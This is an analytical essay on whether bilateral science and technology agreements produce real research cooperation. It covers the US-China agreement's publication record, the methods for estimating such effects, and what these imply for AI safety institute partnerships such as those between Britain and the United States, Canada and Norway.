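# Do bilateral technology agreements produce cooperation on AI safety?

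## What the agreements are and what would count as success

In a science and technology agreement, two governments formally set a general framework for research cooperation, often without committing money. They typically list fields of interest, decide how to handle intellectual property, and provide for exchanges of students and researchers. Governments have signed such agreements since at least the 1930s. Since 2024, several have also signed documents on AI safety, including the memorandum between Britain and the United States, in the hope that their experts will test AI systems together and develop common methods. It is an open question whether signing an agreement leads to such joint work, even for the older agreements, which have had decades to produce results.

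### Agreements, memoranda and the bodies that carry them out

Whether a document binds the governments that sign it depends on what they intend, which officials infer from the wording. In the US Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer*, "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" point to a binding agreement, while "intend", "expect" and "participants" point to a political statement. A memorandum of understanding sets out what two governments or agencies intend to do together and is usually non-binding. *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), treats the memorandum as the most common form of political commitment that creates no legal rights or obligations.

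The vocabulary varies by country. "Will" suggests a binding promise on the American list, whereas Australian drafters use it to avoid the binding "shall". A disclaimer is safer than relying on word choice. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ends with one, which says that the statement creates no rights or obligations and that any cooperation depends on each side's "available resources".

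An agreement's legal force matters less for research than one might expect, because two governments can bind themselves to protect each other's inventions without requiring anyone to do an experiment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) reports that supporters of the 1979 agreement between the United States and China see merit in its guiding cooperation "without mandating activity".

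President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China agreement, but neither the White House nor the Chinese leadership runs research projects. The agencies, funders or institutes that have to carry out what the governments signed are called implementing bodies. They sign narrower agreements under the general one, which officials therefore call an umbrella. The Congressional Research Service estimates that about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements accompany the US-China agreement, in fields from agriculture to nuclear fusion. According to the Department of Energy, only governments, their agencies and international organisations can be parties to a binding agreement, but a laboratory may sign a memorandum.

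A joint committee of officials from both sides sits above the agencies and meets periodically to set priorities and review progress. The US-China committee is supposed to meet every year, but the heads of the two lead agencies usually attend only every second year. In the years between, a smaller "Executive Secretariat" meets instead. The name can mislead, because a secretariat in the fuller sense is a permanent paid staff that runs the cooperation. Most umbrella agreements rely on officials who also have other jobs.

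### How many there are, and how little anyone knows about their effects

Trade and security treaties have central registers, but until recently science agreements had none. Rüffin (2021) filled part of the gap with *B-STA-R*, a dataset of more than 1,138 bilateral agreements from 1937 to 2020, mostly between G20 and OECD members. It links to the full text of over 850 of them. The WZB, the Berlin research centre where Rüffin worked, rates about 78 per cent of the entries as highly reliable in its final project report, *Abschlussbericht B-STA-R*.

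Any such total is approximate. China's science ministry reports 115 intergovernmental agreements, but *China's use of formal science and technology agreements* (2023) could not identify all of them. Counting only umbrella agreements also leaves out the many sub-agreements made under them. The United States has 60 science and technology agreements and over 2,000 sub-agreements.

Few studies have examined what the agreements achieve. When introducing the dataset in 2021, Rüffin cited only a handful and listed as a question for future work whether the agreements have "any effects at all" on scientific networks. Rüffin and Schreiterer had found in *Science and Technology Agreements in the Toolbox of Science Diplomacy* (2017) that practitioners and scholars tend to regard the agreements as highly effective, although little was known about their impact. They also found that an agreement can mean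 different things to the people who negotiate it. A foreign ministry may want a visible gesture of friendship, while a research funder wants a joint call for proposals.

### AI safety institutes and their reasons to cooperate

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, though some now use "security" or "standards" in their names. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. Their central activity is safety evaluation, which includes testing whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or misuse biology. They also do research, develop standards and deal with other governments. The British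 institute began with around £100 million and the American one with $10 million.

Ten members, from Kenya to the European Union, now belong to a network of institutes that test AI models. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute explains that the members need to cooperate because companies build and deploy AI across borders. Two institutes may well test the same model, and if their methods differ, nobody can tell whether a difference in the results comes from the model or from the test. Governments also hope to combine their strengths. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) pairs Canadian strength in AI research with British experience in testing.

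A more delicate reason is that the British institute depends on early access to models, and so needs good relations with the US government. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It dropped the request after 17 days, and access resumed. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presented the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work.

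### From signature to shared practice

An agreement must go through several steps before it changes how anyone works. An implementing body must take on the task and get money and staff for it. Those staff must then work with their counterparts to produce an output, which is something the partners made or did together, such as a paper, a test, a tool or a funded project. Meetings and statements do not count as outputs. The last step is shared practice, where both sides adopt the same or compatible methods, tools or standards.

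*Tools for International Cooperation* (Boekholt, 2019), a study for the European Commission, drew on the experience of ministries and agencies in 15 countries. Some of their officials discussed the awkwardness of being handed a politically signed agreement as a "fait accompli". Many countries earmark no budget in advance, so the funds have to come from an agency's ordinary programmes. An essay on science diplomacy from the Hoover Institution (2024) warns that agreements can raise unrealistic expectations of funding, which seems plausible when ministers announce a partnership that an agency must then pay for. Agencies can also run short of staff. The European Commission study reports that the number of agreements has grown so much that smaller countries struggle to maintain them all.

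Even a funded programme depends on the other country's willingness to cooperate. In 2019 China cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, while the umbrella agreement between the two countries remained in force. In other cases, policy dialogue between the partners becomes less intense shortly after signing, as Fikkers and Horvat found in a 2014 review quoted by Boekholt. In the most extreme cases, the agreement is dormant, meaning it is still in force but little or nothing happens under it.

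Activity may also continue for years without producing anything an outsider could inspect. In their November 2026 statement, Britain and Norway plan to share best practices on testing, exchange knowledge of AI risks and explore "other opportunities for practical cooperation". They name coordinating ministries, which some governments do not do, but they don't name a particular test, paper or tool. Such exchanges may be useful to the participants, but they leave very little evidence for judging the partnership later.

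In 2026 the institutes' network completed its first best-practice guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and elicit a model's best performance. The guidance is an output, and it becomes shared practice when institutes follow it in their tests. Inspect, the British institute's testing software, is already shared practice, since several other national institutes use it. But Inspect is open source, so an institute can download it without any agreement between governments.

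### What to measure

Officials disagree about what counts as success. Participants in Boekholt's study offered seven kinds: smooth administration, the number of good proposals, projects started, continued contact between partners, positive feedback from scientists, more joint papers and better relations with the other government. An agreement can meet some of these standards without producing a single experiment. Participants added that the agreements often lack clear objectives or targets, which also makes failure hard to establish.

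For cooperation on AI safety the sensible test is output and, beyond it, shared practice. The available measures capture these unevenly.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Papers with authors at institutions in both countries | Misses unpublished work and counts nominal authors |
| Joint projects | Research that both sides fund or staff | Financial records are poor, and the project might have gone ahead anyway |
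| Joint tests | AI systems that institutes test together or by an agreed method | Outsiders depend on what the institutes choose to announce |
| Shared practice | The same or compatible methods, tools or standards in use on both sides | Hard to date, and can spread without an agreement |

Co-authorship is the most common measure in this research because it is convenient. Thakur, Wang and Cozzens, who interviewed researchers with international papers on biofuels, note that the data are cheap and plentiful, that anyone can verify them, and that collecting them does not disturb the researchers being studied. Co-authorship also suits bilateral agreements reasonably well, since two-country papers remain the most common form of cross-border co-authorship, according to *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (2026).

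The measure, however, relies on collaborators publishing together. How often they do depends on what counts as collaboration. Thakur and colleagues cite a small university study by Melin and Persson in which only 5 per cent of authors had been in a collaboration that produced no joint paper. Laudel (2002), in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, asked scientists about their collaborations in more detail and found that about half left no trace in formal publications and a further third earned only an acknowledgement. The results most likely differ because Laudel's interviews picked up smaller contributions, such as advice or the loan of a technique, which few people would regard as collaborations that failed to produce a paper.

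A count of authors also measures cooperation only if everyone listed did some of the work. In *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, a pooled analysis of surveys, 26 per cent of researchers regarded at least one co-author on a given paper as honorary. The figure was 51 per cent when respondents instead reported who had done what and the analysts checked the answers against medical journals' authorship rules. The underlying surveys were of low quality, and the strict rules class many people who did contribute something as honorary. Among social scientists, *And the credit goes to …* found one or more honorary authors by those rules on about 43 per cent of 1,881 papers, but could clearly identify only 134 individuals who had contributed nothing. A single honorary author abroad is enough for a domestic paper to be counted as an international one.

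All of this applies to universities, where people want to publish, but a testing institute often has good reason not to. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about evaluations, but advises evaluators to withhold datasets on chemical, biological and cyber threats. Britain and Canada intend to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. A warning sent that way could be the partnership's most valuable product, but it would never appear in a database of papers. A low paper count is therefore weak evidence that an AI safety partnership is failing. Joint tests, common tools and guidance are better evidence, though the institutes decide which of them to make public.

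### What would have happened anyway

The effect of an agreement is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had nobody signed. Suppose that researchers in two countries write 100 joint papers in 2010, and that the annual number grows by 10 per cent a year because more students move between their universities. The governments sign an agreement in 2015, when the number is about 161, and by 2020 it has reached 259. That is a rise of about 60 per cent, but the same 10 per cent growth would have produced it without the agreement, so the agreement's effect is zero. Had the number reached 280, the agreement might account for 21 papers, not the 119 found by simply comparing 2020 with 2015.

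Real signatories often resemble this pair. Officials told Boekholt that statistics on joint papers and patents can help them choose partner countries, which means signing where cooperation is already visible. Politics has a similar effect. Rüffin observes that signings between 1950 and 1990 roughly followed the thaws and freezes of the Cold War, and that South Africa's agreements surged after 1995, as apartheid gave way to elected government. A thaw also makes it easier to get visas and attend conferences, so joint research could be expected to grow even without an agreement. Countries that already cooperate, or are about to, tend to be the ones that sign. This is called selection, and it makes the agreements look more effective than they are.

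The US-China case shows how hard it is to separate an agreement's effects from other causes. The agreement dates from 1979, and American researchers now write more papers with colleagues in China than with those in Germany, Japan or Britain. But over the same period China became the world's second-largest spender on research, which would have made it an attractive partner under almost any diplomatic arrangement. AI safety partnerships raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Britain and Canada renewed theirs in October 2026, when they already had a 2024 partnership, a 2025 agreement on growth and innovation, and long-standing intelligence ties. If their institutes run a joint test next year, any of these could be the reason.

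Selection can also make agreements look less effective than they are. China has signed agreements with dozens of middle- and lower-income countries, possibly to build political goodwill, and where a partner has few laboratories, even a well-run agreement will yield few papers. To separate the effect of signing from the reasons for signing, researchers need to compare the signatories with similar pairs of countries that did not sign, or at least know the trend before the agreement.

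## Publication records before and after agreements

The simplest test of an agreement is to count joint papers before and after governments sign it. The best-documented case is the US-China agreement of January 1979. Researchers in the two countries published three joint papers in 1978. *Recent Developments in China-U.S. Cooperation in Science* (Wagner, Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2014) reports 2,594 for 2000 and 20,371 for 2012. By 2011 China had become the United States' largest research partner.

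### From three papers to twenty thousand

Three papers in a single year are too few to project what would have happened without the agreement. Carter and Deng also signed it only weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington wanted ties with China at the time to counter the Soviet Union. A count of papers therefore cannot separate the effect of the agreement from that of the wider improvement in relations.

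Joint papers increased by an average of about 36 per cent a year between 1978 and 2000, and by about 19 per cent a year from then until 2012. Fast early growth is to be expected, since there were only three joint papers in 1978. If the agreement had a distinct effect, it might appear as a change in the growth rate a few years after signing, but data for only 1978, 2000 and 2012 are too sparse to show one.

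The 2012 figure also includes papers whose Chinese and American authors may have had little contact with each other. Wagner and colleagues counted any paper with at least one address in each country, and about 35 per cent of the 2012 papers also had authors in a third country. The average number of authors per paper rose from about 15 in 2000 to 41 in 2012, probably because papers from a few very large projects, such as particle physics experiments, have hundreds or thousands of authors. Even so, about 13,000 papers in 2012 involved only the two countries, five times the total for 2000.

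Estimates also depend on the choice of database. Wagner and colleagues put China's share of American international papers at 11 per cent in 2012, while the US National Science Board, using a narrower set of journals, put it at 16.2 per cent. Both found a rising share, but combining figures from different sources does not produce a reliable series.

### The argument that cooperation grows from below

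Little government money was set aside for US-China research cooperation. Wagner and colleagues note that the joint commission overseeing the relationship has no direct budget authority. US agencies award most research money by competition to applicants in the United States, who often have limited ability to share it with a foreign partner. The National Science Foundation gave more than $15 million to Americans working with China, but they won it in open competition rather than from a dedicated fund. Small sums did go directly to joint projects, notably in clean energy.

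Meanwhile, the number of researchers in China rose from 695,000 in 2000 to 1.6 million in 2008, and the country's research spending grew by about 18 per cent a year after inflation. The government paid for scholars to work in the United States, and Chinese scientists could earn money for publishing in refereed journals. Chinese scientists also came to lead more of the joint work. In 2000 the first author of a joint paper, usually the person who led the research, was about equally likely to be Chinese or American. By 2012 there were 11,319 papers with a Chinese first author and 7,391 with an American one.

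Wagner and colleagues contrast China with Russia. During the 1990s the US government spent more than $300 million a year to encourage civilian uses of Russian science and build research ties. Russia's share of American international papers reached 3.9 per cent in 1997, making Russia the tenth-largest partner, but fell to 2.7 per cent in 2008 and 2.4 per cent in 2012. China's share rose without comparable American spending. They infer that scientists' interest in working together and China's growing ability to do good research drove cooperation more than political incentives did.

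The Russian half of the comparison is weaker than it looks. Russia's share of Americans' international papers fell from 3.9 per cent in 1997 to 2.4 per cent in 2012, but the number of papers Americans wrote with Russians still rose if their international papers as a whole grew by more than about 63 per cent. They very probably did, since Wagner and colleagues' counts imply that the total more than doubled after 2000. The $300 million a year is also a figure for the 1990s, and most of the recorded fall came later. If spending shrank after that decade, the same figures would fit the opposite conclusion, that money sustained the relationship while the funding lasted.

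Russian science was in decline, falling from ninth to sixteenth place in one international ranking between 2000 and 2012. This supports the paper's point about capacity, but it makes Russia a poor test of the effect of funding, because nobody knows how few joint papers there would have been without the programme. Because the two cases differ in money, capacity and politics, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. The cases do show that joint papers can multiply without a dedicated American fund, and that a large fund does not guarantee lasting growth.

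China's papers with many other countries also rose during these years, as the capacity explanation would predict, but many of those countries had agreements too. *China's use of formal science and technology agreements* found science agreements with at least 52 countries and broader agreements, covering science along with subjects such as education, with another 64. Together these cover at least 116 countries, which leaves few without an agreement for comparison. China signed the earliest agreements in the 1950s with communist states and turned to scientifically advanced countries in the late 1970s. According to the study, these later agreements opened opportunities for cooperation, but its summary of findings reports no link between signing and joint publication.

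Changes in the databases could also account for part of the growth. Indexing services have added Chinese journals, which makes research that previously went uncounted look new. The effect on joint papers was probably small. In 2012 the Web of Science, the index that Wagner and colleagues used, covered only 161 journals published in China, about 1.6 per cent of its list, which is too few to explain an eightfold rise.

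The size of two countries' research systems explains more of their joint output than an agreement does. Two countries with huge research systems will write many papers together even if their researchers have no particular preference for each other. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) models how much countries favour each other as partners, separately from how much they publish. It finds that the preference between the United States and China is minimal, and often close to negative, despite four decades under an umbrella agreement.

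The agreements could still have helped, and Wagner and colleagues themselves accept that the US-China agreements removed barriers and provided platforms for cooperation. If those agreements led to more joint papers, they most likely did so through students. The Congressional Research Service credits the 1979 agreement with providing the framework for Chinese students and scholars to study in the United States, where about 124,000 Chinese graduate students were enrolled in 2023. Those who return home often keep writing papers with their former teachers. The agreement may therefore have contributed to some papers that seem to have come from scientists' own interests. However, student visas do not legally depend on a science agreement, and American universities would have had good reason to recruit in China without one.

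The agreement also covered government work that a count of papers undervalues, because it counts every paper equally. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a decades-long joint study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and influenza surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine.

### Decline while the agreement was in force

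In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, a law restricting scientific cooperation with China. Wagner and colleagues thought in 2014 that such political opposition might have little effect, because scientists were cooperating for their own reasons. Later evidence, some of it from Wagner, counts against that prediction.

Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns*, found that US-China papers fell from 2.71 per cent of the world's total in 2019 to 2.36 per cent in 2021. To test whether the pandemic was responsible, they compared China's collaboration with Europe. Closed borders and laboratories should have reduced that too, but the China-Europe share of world papers kept growing, though more slowly. The US-China decline had also begun in 2019, before the pandemic. Wagner and Cai conclude that political tension contributed more to the decline than the pandemic did. Their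 comparison is good evidence that the pandemic was not the only cause. However, the US-Europe share was also falling, so part of the decline may have come from causes within the United States rather than from its relationship with China.

Other analysts disagree about when the growth stopped. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* cites official American figures that peak in 2017. ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, cites a Japanese government analysis that dates the first decline to 2021. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, which covers only technologies the institute considers critical, dates the peak to 2019. *Global research collaboration is changing*, from Clarivate, the company that owns the Web of Science, also dates the peak to 2019.

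| Source | What it counts | Last year before the fall | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quincy Institute | All joint papers | 2017, about 55,000 | About 45,000 in 2022 |
| Wagner and Cai | Joint papers as a share of the world's | 2019, 2.71 per cent | 2.36 per cent in 2021 |
| ETO | All joint papers | 2020 | Down 5 per cent in 2021, the first fall in 28 years |
| ASPI | Papers on 74 critical technologies, weighted by each country's authors | 2019 | A clear decline, though the United States is still China's largest partner |
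| Clarivate | Joint articles and reviews | About 2019 | No return to the level before 2021 |

*The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (National Science Board, 2026) reports that American researchers contributed to nearly 240,000 international papers in 2024, and that 23 per cent of these had a Chinese co-author. Britain came second with 15 per cent. The Chinese share is about 55,000 papers, as many as at the supposed peak in 2017. Either the number recovered after 2022 or the newer edition counts a larger body of papers than the older one did. Clarivate found no recovery in its database. The number of joint papers may therefore have fallen by a fifth since 2017 or hardly at all, but the sources all show that the long period of rapid growth has ended.

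Research collaboration between the United States and China has probably weakened relative to other partnerships. The Quincy Institute reports that between 2017 and 2024 the number of papers American researchers wrote with colleagues in the European Union grew by 21 per cent and the number with colleagues in India nearly doubled, while the number with colleagues in China fell. According to Clarivate, China's joint papers with Britain, Germany and Australia dipped after 2021 and then recovered.

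Some of the most dramatic figures owe much to the way collaboration is measured. ASPI calculates "collaboration intensity" by dividing the number of joint papers by the geometric mean of the two countries' total output (the square root of their product). If Chinese output quadruples while American output and the number of joint papers stay the same, the geometric mean doubles and the intensity halves, even though the two countries produce as many joint papers as before. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner 2026) shows a similar pattern. China's annual output more than doubled between 2018 and 2025, with most of the growth in purely domestic papers, and the international share fell in every field with usable data, including fields that no security policy had targeted.

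### Visas, investigations and money

The political explanation for the drop rests on its timing and on who stopped writing papers. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against trade-secret theft that led to investigations of many academics with Chinese ties. The government also tightened visas for Chinese students and scholars that year. Between 2019 and 2021 the number of researchers with posts in both countries fell by more than 20 per cent, according to an analysis reported by Scientific American. Many of China's joint papers come from Chinese nationals abroad who work with someone in China. Wagner and Cai suspect that the loss of these researchers explains most of the drop, but they say this needs more study.

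The dates fit some of these causes better than others. Research takes a year or more to appear in print, so if joint papers peaked in 2017, a campaign launched in 2018 cannot have started the fall. A peak in 2019 would fit that explanation much better. Chen (2026), in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*, reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States fell from a high of 372,532 in 2019–20 to 265,919 in 2024–25. That drop came too late to have started the decline in joint papers, though it may be prolonging it.

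The pattern across subjects also suggests a political cause, at least for work between the United States and China. The Quincy Institute found that over a decade, joint papers on advanced neural network applications fell by 54 per cent and those on advanced wireless communication by about the same, while those on genetic associations rose by 78 per cent. Wagner's 2026 figures, which cover all of China's partners, show a different pattern. China's international share fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in sensitive fields such as computer science and engineering, but by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing and similar subjects. The two findings can both be correct if Chinese engineers and computer scientists replaced American colleagues with colleagues from other countries.

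US-China collaboration also weakened in AI research. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford University figures in which the number of AI papers co-written by US and Chinese researchers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2021. It attributes a fall between 2020 and 2024 in the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors to reduced collaboration between the two countries.

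In Britain, public money seems to have had less influence than politics on joint research with China. ASPI reports that Britain's national grants agency spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and only £400,000 in 2022, but the number of papers British researchers write with Chinese colleagues has returned to its pre-2021 level. Grants can take years to produce papers, so the cuts may still reduce that number. For now, the British figures support part of what Wagner and colleagues argued in 2014, that scientists will keep writing together without a dedicated fund. Scientists seem much less able to do so when one government treats their contacts as a security risk.

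### The lapse and the narrower renewal

The science agreement was in force throughout the downturn. The first Trump administration extended it in June 2018, with changes to protect intellectual property. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative the same year. The number of joint papers might have fallen further without the agreement, but the agreement did not keep it growing.

The five-year term ended in August 2023. The governments twice extended the agreement by six months while they negotiated, then let it lapse on 27 August 2024. On 13 December they signed a protocol extending it for another five years. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) gives the starting date as 27 August, so the extension formally covers the gap of three and a half months. The gap is no use as a natural experiment because it was short, officials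 were negotiating throughout, and papers published in those months came from research done earlier.

The new text is much narrower. CSIS says that earlier versions explicitly covered universities and students as well as governments, and extended to the social sciences and humanities. The new one covers only work between governments in the hard sciences. It adds an annex on sharing data and a promise not to detain or intimidate scientists, which the Americans wanted because they feared for scholars doing fieldwork in China. Lan (2024), in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, lists climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality among the fields that remain. Wagner, in *Science and research security in a globalising world*, suggests that the word "renewal" may be misleading.

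The new limits in the US-China science agreement cover AI. The State Department said in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". The Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* names AI and quantum computing among these technologies. A joint test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon is arguably not "development". But an American agency that wanted to run one would have to persuade officials in its own government, who must clear technological projects in advance, according to China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025). The two governments have held their talks on AI outside the agreement.

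These revisions suggest that agreements reflect political changes more than they cause them. The United States added intellectual property protections in 2018 and removed universities in 2024, both times after attitudes to China had hardened. ASPI notes that New Zealand's 2023 renewal with China dropped nanotechnology and superconductors from its priorities but kept health, food and environmental science. In each case, officials updated the agreement to match a policy change already under way.

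Signing the extension has not revived official cooperation either. CSIS describes work between the two governments as still "highly constrained", and says the US National Institutes of Health has barred its grant holders from sharing their funding with foreign collaborators. In April 2025, press reports cited by China IPR said that the State Department planned to close the office that handles science agreements. *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) reports that Congress was discussing a ban on using federal research funds for work with certain Chinese entities. According to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities in July 2026 to its list of foreign institutions engaged in "problematic activities", which now has 130 names, 88 of them Chinese. The renewed agreement commits both sides to use their "best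 efforts" to admit each other's staff and equipment promptly, but only for activities under the agreement, which no longer include university research.

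## Studies that compare cooperation with and without an agreement

A better test than a before-and-after count is to compare the growth in cooperation between countries that signed an agreement with the growth between similar pairs that did not. The pairs that did not sign provide an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement. Economists call this method difference-in-differences and have applied it to visas, investment treaties and membership of the European Union. Nobody appears to have used it to estimate directly how much bilateral science agreements raise co-authorship, so the evidence has to come from studies of related questions.

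### How the comparison works

In this invented example, several pairs of countries write an average of 100 joint papers a year before they sign agreements and 180 a year afterwards. Over the same period, similar pairs that do not sign increase from 100 to 160.

| Invented example | Joint papers before | Joint papers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that signed | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| Similar pairs that did not sign | 100 | 160 | 60 |
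| Estimated effect of signing | | | 20 |

The pairs with agreements gained 80 papers. The pairs without agreements gained 60, presumably for reasons that affected everyone, such as cheaper flights or an index that added new journals. Subtracting those 60 leaves an estimated effect of 20 papers, compared with 80 from a before-and-after count alone.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the signing pairs would also have gained 60 papers if they had not signed. The way governments choose partners can make this assumption false. Suppose that ministers chose partners whose universities had just begun to exchange doctoral students, and that the exchanges alone would have brought the total to 175. The agreements then added only 5 papers, but the method still gives an estimate of 20. If ministers instead signed to revive fading relationships that would have produced only 140 papers,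 the agreements added 40, twice the estimate. A government can have both motives. China, for example, wants access to the latest know-how as well as political ties, according to *China's use of formal science and technology agreements*.

The two groups can start at different levels, but then the analyst has to choose between comparing numbers and comparing percentages. If the non-signers had gone from 50 papers to 80, they would have gained 30 papers, or 60 per cent. Subtracting 30 from the signers' gain of 80 gives an effect of 50 papers. Growth of 60 per cent would have taken the signers from 100 papers to 160, so their actual total of 180 gives an effect of 20. Percentages usually make more sense for joint papers, because large research systems gain more papers than small ones in any good year.

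Nobody can observe what the signers would have done without an agreement, but researchers can check whether cooperation followed the same trend among the signers and a comparison group in the years before it. *Scientific collaboration between 'old' and 'new' member states* (Makkonen and Mitze, 2015) covers a case in which the earlier trends differed. It studies the 12 countries that joined the European Union in 2004 and 2007, using joint papers from 1991 to 2012 for all 351 pairs of the 27 members, with pairs of old members as the comparison group. Joint work between the old members and the ten countries that joined in 2004 grew much faster than joint work among the old members, which looks like a large effect of joining.

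A year-by-year analysis showed that the faster growth began in the mid-1990s, soon after the end of communist rule in most of these countries. Makkonen and Mitze call this an anticipation effect. Some researchers may have been preparing for membership, but the new freedom to travel and work with Western colleagues would also have increased the number of joint papers. The result is more convincing for papers written jointly by researchers from different new member states, whose growth exceeded the comparison group's only from 2004.

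Makkonen and Mitze's measure of collaboration can also exaggerate the effect. They expressed each pair's papers as a share of the two countries' joint papers with all EU partners. When French researchers write more papers with Polish colleagues, the French-German share falls even if the number of French-German papers stays the same. Increased collaboration with the new members therefore lowers the comparison group's shares.

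Joining the European Union also changes far more than signing a science agreement does, since it brings full access to the Union's research programmes and, in time, free movement of workers. But Bulgaria and Romania, which joined in 2007, showed no significant gain in joint work with the old members. Among the ten countries that joined earlier, the yearly gains closely followed growth in the number of university researchers. This is consistent with the argument, also made about China, that cooperation depends heavily on a country's capacity to do research.

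Another difficulty is that governments sign in different years. Suppose one pair signed in 2000 and its agreement is still speeding up joint work in 2010, when a second pair signs. A standard analysis partly uses the first pair as a comparison for the second, so it subtracts growth that the first agreement caused, and the estimate comes out too low. Nagengast and Yotov (2025), in *Staggered Difference-in-Differences in Gravity Settings*, corrected for this problem in a study of regional trade agreements and found that existing estimates may be less than half the true effect. Any study of science agreements would need a similar correction, because their signing dates span more than eighty years.

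### What studies of science agreements have found

Nobody has made the direct estimate, for practical reasons. Researchers have had a central list of signing dates only since 2021, and few suitable non-signers remain for comparison. An average across all agreements would also mix active programmes with dormant ones, because both count as signed.

A researcher could get around the shortage of non-signers by comparing pairs that signed in, say, 1995 with pairs that signed in 2010, using only the years before 2010. Both groups wanted an agreement at some point, which reduces the selection problem but does not eliminate it, because improved relations can still determine when a pair signs.

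*How Science and Technology Agreements Affect Bilateral Relations* (Dong Zuozhuang, 2024) applied difference-in-differences to a large sample of bilateral science agreements. Signing an agreement improved trade and diplomatic relations, but the effect was weak and did not grow steadily over time. The study did not measure effects on research.

Dong's explanation is that science agreements are an easy way to start cooperating because they are cheap, flexible and uncontroversial. As contacts between scientists multiply, some move beyond the governments' control and touch on security, which creates suspicion that cancels part of the benefit. This explanation fits the history of the US-China agreement, but a statistical average cannot confirm that the same thing happened elsewhere.

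Selection probably makes even this weak effect look too strong, because relations were often warming before the governments signed. The staggered signing dates could instead make it look too weak. Dong's findings don't cover joint papers, but they weaken the common argument that agreements that lead to little research at least improve relations between the governments.

The closest evidence on research itself concerns agreements signed by the São Paulo Research Foundation (FAPESP), a public funder in Brazil. In *Does international R&D cooperation under institutional agreements have a greater impact*, Henrique, Salles-Filho and colleagues (2023) used FAPESP's records from 1990 to 2018 to compare international collaborations it funded under a cooperation agreement with a foreign institution with those it funded without one.

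The collaborations under agreements did better on citations and on the h-index, which combines how many papers researchers publish with how often they are cited. They also led to more co-authored papers, both within Brazil and with foreign colleagues. But Henrique and colleagues found no significant difference in "scholarly and technological outputs". *What international collaboration really brings*, an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, says that this phrase refers to the number of papers and technological developments, and that the result surprised the researchers.

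An agreement can increase the number of co-authored papers without increasing the total number of papers. For example, if a team publishes ten papers from its grant with or without an agreement, having one might raise the number with co-authors from other institutions from four to seven. Citations could also rise, because each outside co-author has colleagues who are likely to read the work. Alternatively, the agreements may have increased the total number of papers, but by too little for the study to detect.

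Such a result would count as a success for an AI safety partnership if the aim is for two institutes to test models together instead of separately, but not if the aim is to run more tests.

The agreements may not have caused the difference. Henrique and colleagues suspect that institutions give more money, staff and materials to collaborations under an agreement. They add that agreements typically involve whole teams, while other grants may support individual researchers. If so, FAPESP might have achieved the same results by giving larger grants to teams without signing agreements. Stronger research groups may also be more likely to win a place under an agreement, in which case their papers would have attracted more citations anyway.

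The study may understate what agreements do, because everyone in it already had a grant for international work. If a laboratory looks for its first foreign partner because of an agreement, the benefit is the whole collaboration, but the study compares that laboratory only with others that found a partner without an agreement. It therefore measures what an agreement adds to funded cooperation but not how much new cooperation it starts, which is what governments usually hope for when they sign a general framework.

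### Agreements about particular technologies

A much larger estimate comes from energy research. In the OECD working paper *International Technology Agreements for Climate Change*, Haščič, Johnstone and Kahrobaie (2012) examined patents from 33 countries between 1970 and 2009 in seven technologies that could limit climate change. They counted co-inventions, meaning patents whose inventors live in different countries. Countries that belonged to an international agreement on a technology co-invented significantly more in that technology. The researchers calculated that if the remaining countries joined, co-invention would rise by about 90 per cent in wind power and fuel cells, and by more in biofuels, solar power and carbon capture.

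Unlike most bilateral science agreements, these agreements are multilateral and cover specific work. A country that joins one gains several possible partners at once, and if the agreement is on wind power, it knows which engineers to send. An umbrella agreement may list a dozen fields and leave officials to decide later whether to do anything in them. The OECD estimate is therefore better evidence for a narrow agreement between AI testing institutes than for a broad declaration on science and technology.

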